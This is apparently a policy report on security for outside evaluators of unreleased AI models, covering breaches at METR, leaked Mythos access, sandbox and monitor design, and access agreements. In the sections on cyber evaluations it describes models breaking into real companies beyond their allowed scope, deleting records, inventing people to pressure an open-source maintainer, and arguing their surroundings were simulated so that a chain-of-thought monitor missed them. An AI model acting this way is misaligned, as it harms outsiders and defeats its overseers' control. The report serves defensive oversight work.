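In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may also have wanted access to frontier models. With the help of AI agents, they tried passwords stolen elsewhere, attempted to get login tokens, scanned METR's new services and sent phishing messages to staff.

Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The queries were supposed to return only public data, but a bug allowed access to unpublished results. These should all have come from public models, but somebody had mistakenly loaded some sensitive model output into the database, so anyone who found the bug could in principle have accessed it.

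An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR, which took the service offline and paid a reward. The hackers had briefly tried the same service. METR believes they obtained nothing, because they would have had to discover the bug, identify the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing a single error message. METR's records show no sign of this.

After the warning, METR shut down nearly all its public services and blocked internal access to sensitive data while it investigated. A few days later, it put the vulnerable service back online without having noticed the bug, but the hackers didn't return to it.

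METR now runs its public services in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a mistake in one should no longer expose the other. It has also hired a security lead, shut down old infrastructure, shortened the life of its credentials and extended its logging of database queries.

In March, the stolen key could not open anything sensitive because sensitive material was kept separate from ordinary material. That separation also depended on people putting data in the right database, and in May someone put data in the wrong one. An evaluator should therefore check automatically which model produced each transcript before storing it, and reject any transcript that doesn't belong in that database.

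Most of the evidence comes from METR itself, which shared its account with several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording. But the account is unusually frank about mistakes, and labs continued to work with METR, which in September published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

### April 2026: Mythos Preview and a contractor

Researchers and labs also depend on the security of their suppliers. A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to the Reuters story in Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg based its report on documentation and one person familiar with the matter.

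One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Bloomberg, as cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was located. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM.

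The group reportedly used Mythos regularly for harmless tasks such as building websites, partly to avoid attention. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment. The trade site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether the group had lost access.

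If Bloomberg's account is right, the server either failed to check whether this account was allowed to use this model or had the wrong permissions on record. Keeping the address secret can't replace that check, because people can guess it from the addresses of older models. Vetting direct suppliers also has limits, since Anthropic could have inspected its contractor thoroughly and still missed the leak at Mercor.

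The number of people with access also matters. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought this probably gave thousands of people access. He called a leak nearly inevitable and inferred, without giving evidence, that China must already have obtained the model.

Evaluators rely on outside suppliers, including cloud hosts, messaging services and the open-source developers whose tools they use in their test programs. They should list every supplier that stores or passes on a sensitive key or transcript, and stop using any they don't need. The lab should know about the rest.

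### What a small academic group can meet

A hypothetical university group of a professor, a postdoc and two doctoral students wants to study an unreleased model. They can adopt METR's confidentiality rules at almost no cost by using a codename, marking sensitive files, restricting the project to named people and rehearsing how to answer questions. Two hardware keys for each person, at about $50 apiece, would cost $400. Separate laptops for the project would cost several thousand dollars more but would keep the model access key away from the students' games, browser extensions and private experiments.

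Monitoring is much harder. Four people can't watch for alerts at night, run a security department or commission an audit every year. Their university may provide some of this, but its administrators may then be able to read the group's files. Students also leave, want to discuss their work at conferences and need to publish a thesis. METR had a security certification and outside consultants and still took three weeks to notice that its key had been stolen, so a lab shouldn't expect a small group to do better.

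The group should try to hold as little sensitive material as possible. If the lab keeps the transcripts on its own servers and the researchers read them there, a stolen laptop contains much less. The lab can issue an access key that expires daily, works only from the project's laptops and has a spending cap. With those arrangements, the group could safely query an unreleased model with its safeguards still in place.

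For a model without safeguards, the group would also need somebody to monitor its sessions and respond quickly to alerts, which in practice means the lab, the university's security team or a shared facility. The group shouldn't keep architecture details or training records on its own systems. The researchers could still study such material at the lab, or send analysis code for the lab to run.

A lab that required a security programme as large as METR's for every kind of access would exclude most academics without much benefit. Someone studying how an unreleased model explains its answers, with its safeguards on, needs less protection than a team testing the model's knowledge of pathogens.

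### Certification, lab-issued devices and shared facilities

A group that needs more than its university can provide has three main options.

| | Certification | Lab-issued devices | Shared secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | An outside check of the group's own controls | Laptops that the lab configures, monitors and can disable | Secure rooms, computers and security staff for several groups |
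| Main weakness | Weak evidence of resistance to a skilled attacker | The lab can watch the research; every lab needs its own device | Travel and waiting; one break-in could expose several labs' material |
| Best suited to | Permanent evaluators that hold keys and transcripts | A short project with one lab | Academics who need sensitive access repeatedly |
| Likely payer | The evaluator | The lab | Governments, foundations or several labs together |

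Certification makes the most sense for an organisation like METR, which can show one report to every lab. A four-person group would spend much of its time on the paperwork and still have nobody to answer an alert. Lab-issued devices solve that problem quickly, but the group loses some independence because the lab manages them.

A shared facility is the most promising option for academics, provided that enough groups use it. Suppose that certification and monitoring would cost each group c dollars a year and that the facility costs F dollars a year to run. The facility is cheaper for n groups when

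F / n < c, or n > F / c.

Using invented figures of $600,000 for the facility and $50,000 for each group, the facility would pay for itself from the thirteenth group onwards. Some universities already run secure rooms for medical records or defence research, and extending one would cost less than building from scratch. The operator would need to separate the labs' projects as strictly as METR separates its own, or the facility would become an attractive target.

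Nobody has settled who should pay for these security measures. The Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding among the field's unsolved problems. Only large evaluators can afford sensitive work if they have to cover the expense themselves. If a lab pays, it gains influence over the people judging its model, and it might withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding.

There is a strong case for charging the labs, since most of the spending protects their secrets. If several labs each paid a fixed amount into an independently managed fund, that would weaken the financial link between any one lab and its evaluators. Each lab should also pay for the devices it requires. Whoever provides free computing credits should cap spending on them, as METR's experience in March shows.

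### Ending access

When an evaluation ends, the lab can disable its own accounts and keys, but only the researchers can find the copies on their side, and they need to know when the work ends. In September Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts and confidential information for eight weeks, extendable by mutual consent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If access can be extended, someone has to tell the evaluator's administrators about every extension, or they may cut people off too early or leave old permissions in place.

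When the access ends, the researchers should take these steps:

1. Stop all scheduled jobs and agents that use the model.
2. Delete the keys from laptops, servers, code and password managers, then confirm with the lab that the old keys no longer work.
3. Remove everyone from the project's channels, folders and transcript permissions. If one person leaves early, do this for that person on the same day and replace any credentials they could have copied.
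4. Return the lab's devices without wiping them, unless the lab asks for this.
5. List the remaining transcripts, notes, private code and backups, and decide with the lab what to delete.
6. Confirm the deletion in writing, including the date on which the last backup will expire.
7. Keep the codename and the confidentiality rules in force until the lab has made the information public.

Step 5 can cause a dispute because the lab wants the transcripts deleted, but the researchers may need them to defend a finding that the lab later contests. An encrypted archive held by a third party can satisfy both sides if neither can open or delete it alone.

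### Reporting a breach

If researchers suspect that someone has stolen a key, they should tell the lab immediately, even if they don't yet know how it happened. The lab can disable the key within minutes and may have a record of what the thief asked the model. At the rate of the March theft, every three days of delay would cost another $86,000 in credits. If the stolen key gives access to a model with its safeguards off, a delay could allow harm far worse than the financial loss.

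The researchers should then block the affected person's access and replace all credentials that the attacker could have reached. They should copy the compromised machines before wiping them, as METR did, because wiping destroys the evidence. If other labs' material was on the same system, the researchers should warn those labs too. They should describe what was exposed without revealing which other labs they work with.

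The first notice should state when the incident was discovered, which models and data are affected, what the researchers have shut down, and what they have not yet checked. Early conclusions are often incomplete. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions in July and found three break-ins by its models, but it had missed a set of sessions and did not learn of a fourth break-in until August.

That July investigation also gives an idea of how quickly a large company reports. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day, and notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. It told the public on 30 July. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not respond until Anthropic contacted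 them. Three days is too long for a first warning, even if a full explanation takes longer.

Researchers can wait to publish an account of a theft until doing so no longer helps an attacker. METR published its own on 31 August, more than five months after the March theft began. It could wait because it had already alerted the company whose key was stolen.

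## Keeping the model contained while outsiders test it

Even if researchers protect every key and transcript, they can still cause a breach if the model they are testing attacks somebody else's computer. This risk comes from agents, which are models connected to tools. A program runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step, often for many hours. In a cybersecurity test, many of those commands are attacks, which are harmless only if they can't reach a real system.

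The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information, the "flag". Testers often turn off the filters that would block an attack, and they repeat the exercise many times, which gives a rare mistake more chances to occur.

### The tests that Irregular built

Most of the cases that became public in 2026 began in environments that the evaluator Irregular had built for AI labs. These environments should have been cut off from the internet, but a setup error left them connected.

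Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed in July, a model got into a real organisation's systems. Four involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a company whose web address matched the name of Irregular's fictional target. The model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

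The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and went unnoticed for about seven months, longer than any of the others. Anthropic (2026) says staff found it while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious. It also updated its account of the Opus 4.7 case to say that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

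Other labs had used the same environment. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and then used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had told OpenAI about this on 29 July. It had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

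Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. In a statement included in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access. According to an unnamed source in Mann's original report, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it changed the victim's internal systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the victim's website again shared its name with the fictitious target.

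Google's case happened in May but was the last to become public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported it, that its Gemini model had got into protected systems at three companies. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the breaches because the model stopped each time and its safety checks had worked as intended. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Irregular had informed all the affected labs in late July, so the public learned of the breaches about seven weeks after Google did. The three companies heard before the public did. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes a statement by Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, that Google had made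 sure they knew.

These cases can't be added up to get a number of victims. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that models from several customers attacked the same domain, so the labs' separate disclosures probably count one company more than once. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but gives no total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objected that an outside reader can't verify anything in the post. He also noticed that the post gives three explanations for the shared name: somebody made a mistake, the real domain was too obscure to find, and new domains can appear after a test is designed. Checking names again before every run would solve only the last problem.

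Irregular built the environment and chose the name, so it is mainly at fault. But Anthropic's prompt wrongly ruled out internet access, an error Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic accepts that either company could have tested the connections beforehand or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have been enough, because a random 1,000 of the 141,006 would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six.

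### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they would work under the same conditions as a human attacker, who can download tools. It had often tested models this way before. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

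In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the model also mistook two unconnected software developers for targets. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

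The institute was responsible for this setup. It had opened the connection and used its status as a trusted tester to have the labs' cyber filters switched off. The prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it gave no rules for using the internet. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the technical report's admission that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also gave the agent reason to think the task had no permitted solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

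General security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, when it flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff ended every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI says it learned of its model's involvement six days later, on 3 August.

One in 12 of these runs went wrong, a far higher rate than Irregular reported. The two organisations counted different things, and UK AISI's figure comes mostly from one model. Still, hard tasks with an open connection and vague rules seem to cause much more trouble than an average across all tests would suggest. A low rate in someone else's environment is therefore weak evidence that a tester's own will have one.

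### How much clear instructions help

If the models attacked real companies only because the prompt had misinformed them, better prompts would solve most of the problem. Anthropic leaned towards this view in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

Anthropic has since changed its mind. In the later assessment, it re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the signs that the network was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most of the re-runs, so the original stop may have been luck. Gemini's three stops deserve the same caution until somebody repeats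 those runs.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of a faulty exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

Clear instructions take almost no effort and would probably have stopped some of the attacks. They can't replace a closed network, because a tester who has never seen a new model work can't know whether it will respond to the instructions as Opus 4.7 did or as Mythos 5 did.

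### What the labs now ask of outside testers

OpenAI promised in its August post to review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover what it expects from testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, and how the two sides notify each other of incidents. These are the right subjects, but the post contains no rules for any of them.

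On 31 August, Anthropic set out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It has asked every such organisation to commit to them and says it also follows them internally. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards are exempt.

A cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the API through which the lab supplies the model. The access keys for that API stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read them. The tester has to verify all this before every evaluation.

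The tester should then have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out. This trial is run offline under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model is told to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, which makes rare escapes easier to catch. If the model could escape in one run out of 1,000, fifty attempts would miss the weakness 95% of the time, but an evaluation of 2,000 runs would have an 86% chance of at least one escape. A model might also hold back during the trial. Finding no way out is therefore only weak evidence that the sandbox is safe, but finding one is a good reason to postpone the test.

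Before a run, the tester also has to confirm that the model can solve the task. Agents that can't reach the intended target tend to look for another one. This happened in two of Anthropic's first three incidents, and in the fourth the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task. Every exercise should therefore include a working way for the model to give up, although Anthropic's list doesn't mention one.

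The prompt should include the written scope, with the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, and should phrase the limits as instructions. If the prompt includes "You do not have internet access" but the network is open, the model has a reason to treat any website it finds as part of the simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network is misconfigured.

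The last requirement is a monitor that checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the exercise's scope during the run, and ends the exercise when the model leaves that scope. Anthropic's version blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect and alerts a person. The company reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, which is encouraging but not surprising, since it built them in response to those incidents.

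Anthropic also tried a different kind of monitor on the same transcripts, one that reviews the chain of thought after a run. It missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly generated arguments that its surroundings were simulated. Testers who build their own monitor should therefore also give it network records, which the model's arguments don't change.

Network records are also easier to interpret in a sealed environment. Irregular says that most monitoring tools flag the attacks that the exercise asks for. A tool that wrongly stopped 1% of harmless runs would raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 runs, and a single real breach could easily get lost among them. But in a sandbox whose only permitted outside connection is to the model, any other connection is a violation that a simple rule can detect. If the sandbox has internet access, the monitor has to judge whether each connection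 serves a permitted purpose.

UK AISI is adopting similar measures after a different kind of failure. It is adding real-time monitoring, finer network controls, and checks that the intended solution works to its simulated networks. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default.

### Who is responsible during a run

The lab and the tester each control part of the experiment. The lab supplies the model, decides which safeguards to remove, and can cut off access. The tester builds the network, picks the targets, and can shut down the machines. Either side may write the prompt. Neither has a full view of the experiment unless they share information, because the lab may not know how the network is set up, and the tester can monitor the model's reasoning only if the lab provides it.

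The lab and the tester should each have the authority to stop a run immediately without the other's agreement, but restarting it should require both to agree. The lab can stop the agent from making further decisions by blocking its access to the model, but programs the agent has already started may keep running on the tester's machines. The tester therefore has to cut those machines' network access at the same time. UK AISI took both steps in July, when it isolated the affected machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

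A named person at the lab should approve the removal of safeguards after seeing a description of the test environment. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester asked about the decision to remove safeguards as well as about the sandbox (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). None of the labs identified who made that decision in their accounts of the Irregular cases.

The lab usually sets the deadline, too. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It doesn't blame the incidents on this schedule, but three days leave little time to test a sandbox at length and solve every exercise by hand. A lab that wants those checks has to allow time for them before the first run.

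### What a test without the internet can miss

In response to the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). One security expert told Semafor that keeping models offline was a basic control. Keeping them offline does, however, limit what a test can show.

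Real attackers use the internet to find tools, documentation and leaked passwords. A model that can't do so may fail at tasks it could complete outside the test, and the lab may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks with internet access, but a third of those solutions require a tool it has to download. In a sealed sandbox without the tool, it will score 40%. Irregular makes this argument for controlled internet access. It has a commercial interest in realistic tests, but UK AISI, which sells nothing, left the connection open for the same reason.

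A tester can recover much of the lost realism without opening the whole internet.

| | Simulated services | Approved connections | Supervised live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can reach | Copies of websites, software libraries and mail servers inside the sandbox | A short list of real addresses, for listed purposes | The public internet, within a written scope |
| What the test may miss | Abilities that depend on anything the copies lack | Attacks that involve other sites or real people | Rare behaviour, because there are few runs |
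| What can go wrong | If the sandbox leaks, the model may take real systems for copies | An approved site may accept uploads as well as downloads | The model harms an outsider before anyone intervenes |
| Main cost | Building the copies and keeping them current | Reviewing each address | Skilled people's time |

Simulated services suit most runs. The tester can copy a large software library into the sandbox so the model has the tools it needs, and can play the part of any people the model writes to. However, good simulations make it more plausible to a model that real services are simulated too. Anthropic's internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet.

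Allowing the model to connect to approved addresses helps when a task needs something too new or too large to copy into the test environment. The list of approved addresses should specify what the model may do at each one, because many sites that offer downloads also let visitors publish things or contact other users. A separate machine that the model can't alter should enforce these limits.

Before a supervised live test, Anthropic's rule is that the lab and the tester work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. A person should also watch the run. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. At 20 hours per run, watching all of UK AISI's 122 runs would take one person 2,440 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Live tests are therefore practical only in small numbers, for questions that the other methods leave open, and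 with targets whose owners have agreed. The best argument for keeping these tests rare is that the model may also contact people who have not agreed to take part.

Testers can use realistic targets even on a closed network. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark, for example, uses real mobile devices, databases and hosted software with their normal defences in place. Testers could install many of these systems in a sealed laboratory, although they would need the operator's cooperation to include a hosted service.

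### A checklist for a cyber evaluation

Suppose a lab asks an outside company to test an unreleased model with its cyber filters off, in 2,000 capture-the-flag runs on a sealed network. Before the first run, somebody has to confirm the following.

| Check | Who confirms it | Who must be told if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A named manager has approved the lowered safeguards after seeing the test design | The lab | The tester, which then doesn't receive the model |
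| Nothing inside the sandbox can reach a public address | An engineer at the tester who didn't build the sandbox; the lab reviews the results | The lab's security team, and any other lab that has used the same setup |
| The model's access keys are outside the sandbox | The tester | The lab, which replaces the keys |
| The model has tried to leave an offline copy of the sandbox and failed | Both, with a person watching | Both security teams, and the maker of any software with a newly found flaw |
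| No fictional name, domain or address belongs to anybody real | The tester, on the day of the run | The lab, and the real owner if earlier runs may have reached them |
| A person or a script has solved each exercise by the permitted route | The tester | The lab, which drops the exercise from the results until it works |
| The model can end an exercise that it can't solve | The tester | The lab's evaluation lead |
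| The prompt states the scope as instructions and agrees with the network as built | Whoever did not write the prompt | The author of the prompt |
| The monitor has the scope and stops a harmless violation that staff have staged | The tester triggers it; the lab confirms that the alert arrived | The people on call at both organisations |
| Each side has stopped a trial run by itself, including programs in the background | Both | The managers who approved the test |
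| Both have a current list of contacts, including nights and weekends | Both | The managers who approved the test |

Any failure should delay the start of testing. If the sandbox has an open connection, the tester also has to search the transcripts of earlier runs, since the same fault may have been there for months. If the search finds that a model reached a real system, the system's owner needs to hear at once, before the lab and the tester have settled who was responsible.

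The tester should repeat the network check after every change to the environment. They should also repeat the name check before every batch of runs, because anyone can register a new domain at any time.

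## What the access agreement should say

The access agreement states what the researchers may examine, whom they may question and what they may tell the public afterwards. Nearly every clause has a security purpose, and several can also protect the lab from criticism.

Early agreements gave evaluators no right to publish. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. By June 2026 it could publish a summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. A communications team looks after a company's reputation, so requiring its approval is hard to justify on security grounds alone. In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms that give some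 evaluators more freedom.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic said on 15 October 2026 that it was developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Reuters described them as follows.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | More information | Close to an employee's |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's approval | Without approval | Without approval |
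| Redaction | Anthropic can refuse the whole text | Anthropic can remove passages, and the evaluator can publicly object | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic devices, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

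News reports disagree about METR's access to customer data, legally privileged information, and details of the model's architecture. Reuters wrote that these remain off limits to METR. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, listed them as things Anthropic may redact. The difference matters to readers of METR's reports. METR can take into account a fact it is allowed to see but not print, and can disclose that its conclusion depends on something secret, but it may never notice a problem if it can't see the fact at all.

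SecureBio has first-tier access, which it is using to check what Anthropic's August risk report concludes about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. New evaluators may not recognise a trade secret, which is a reasonable argument for starting them this way, but a right to redact would solve that problem. A right of approval also covers the evaluator's conclusions, and it gives an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier a reason to avoid disagreeing with the developer.

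### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each have different terms. The table draws on the parties' announcements, as quoted by thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it receives | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records for that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
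| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, flagged behaviour | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, documents behind the company's safety claims | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
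| Goodfire | Model internals during training, to monitor and debug it | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Selected findings as the work proceeds |

METR has the most freedom over its methods. Within the chosen run, it sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope, which they had not done when OpenAI made its announcement. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week assessment with about eight more weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

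The restriction on Transluce is the most troubling publication term in the table. It keeps rivals from learning what an unreleased model can do. But nobody outside OpenAI can test an internal model, so readers can only learn from Transluce that its alignment tests were poor. OpenAI could let Transluce publish a general judgement about the tests without naming the model or giving its scores.

Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's. This work may do more for safety than another public report, but it gives the public little independent scrutiny.

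### What METR had proposed

METR had published its own ideas before either announcement. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, METR set out the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings. On 14 October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

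Another October proposal covered assessing a developer's AI agents for misalignment. METR wanted a broad survey, including internal incidents, to establish the worst plausible outcomes. Mother Jones quotes a passage saying that, for its own experiments, METR would "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" working on similar questions has. That access would include training code and the company's tools for simulating an agent's environment.

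Anthropic's third tier comes fairly close to this, but it bans sharing the architecture. Training code normally specifies the architecture, so a lab that hides the architecture may have to hide much of the code too. OpenAI's agreement with METR covers a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote was less than METR proposed.

### Scope, staff and duration

Least privilege calls for a narrow scope, since researchers who study one training run don't need the records of ten others. But whoever writes the scope can also leave out awkward questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about abilities and safeguards. Apollo will likewise assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion. Such claims are useful because an assessor can disprove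 them, but this approach misses any problem the company has made no claim about.

An agreement can start with a narrow scope and still let researchers follow a lead. They would request extra material in writing, and the lab would have to answer within a few days and give a reason for any refusal. Apollo has the right to list in its reports the questions it couldn't assess. Every agreement should include that right, because such a list reveals none of the lab's secrets and shows where limits on access hindered the research.

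Labs also vet the people they admit. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI approves each member of the research team in many cases. Background checks protect the lab from spies, but an unlimited right to refuse people lets it exclude a known critic. The agreement should list the grounds for refusal, such as a failed background check or a current job with a competitor. It should also let the evaluator publish how many people the lab turned down.

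The size of the team limits the work as much as the agreement's wording does. Anthropic compares METR's placement to that of the inspectors regulators station in large banks, though banks can't choose their inspectors or send them away. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expects six people to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. His objection seems right for a general audit but weaker for a defined question, which six people can answer if they get the relevant records promptly.

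The agreement should limit how long access lasts, because expiring accounts protect security, but it should count the days from when the lab has delivered the listed records and extend the period if they turn out to be incomplete. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers from METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If OpenAI had held them to the two days first planned, they would have had to write their report from an incomplete record.

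### Systems and interviews

OpenAI's assessors have no access to Slack, so they depend largely on conversations to learn what employees think. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. The arrangement may be somewhat wider, because according to passages Thezvi quotes, OpenAI also promised Transluce access to researchers who can provide context.

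Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask for more people to be approved. The rule has a security purpose, because an employee may not know which projects an outsider is allowed to hear about. But an employee who thinks management is hiding a problem would have to let management know before talking to Apollo.

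Employees also have a recent reason to be careful about talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers before it announced the programme. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Thezvi reports that the stated grounds were inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they make such conversations riskier for other employees. The agreement should protect any employee who answers an evaluator's questions in good faith, and it should allow interviews without a manager present. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion in October was to have lab employees observe embedded teams as they worked, which would have made it harder for staff to speak privately with evaluators.

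Information from conversations is also harder for Apollo to publish, because OpenAI must formally confirm it or Apollo must establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Some check is sensible, since employees can be wrong about work they didn't do. But this requirement does little for security, because redaction already covers secrets, and it gives OpenAI influence over testimony. Apollo's lack of Slack access increases that influence by removing one of the easiest ways to confirm what an employee said.

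Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold records from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The last ground is very broad, since a lab could describe almost all its training records as intellectual property. The agreement should require the lab to identify each withheld record by type and name a less sensitive substitute, such as a summary or a result that the lab's staff compute while the evaluator watches.

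### Confidentiality and redaction

Every arrangement needs a confidentiality clause, and its effect depends on how the agreement defines "confidential." Reuters saw a contract for model evaluations that could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns at the lab, the clause in effect lets the lab approve or block the whole report. Limiting the term to a list of protected categories gives the lab less control.

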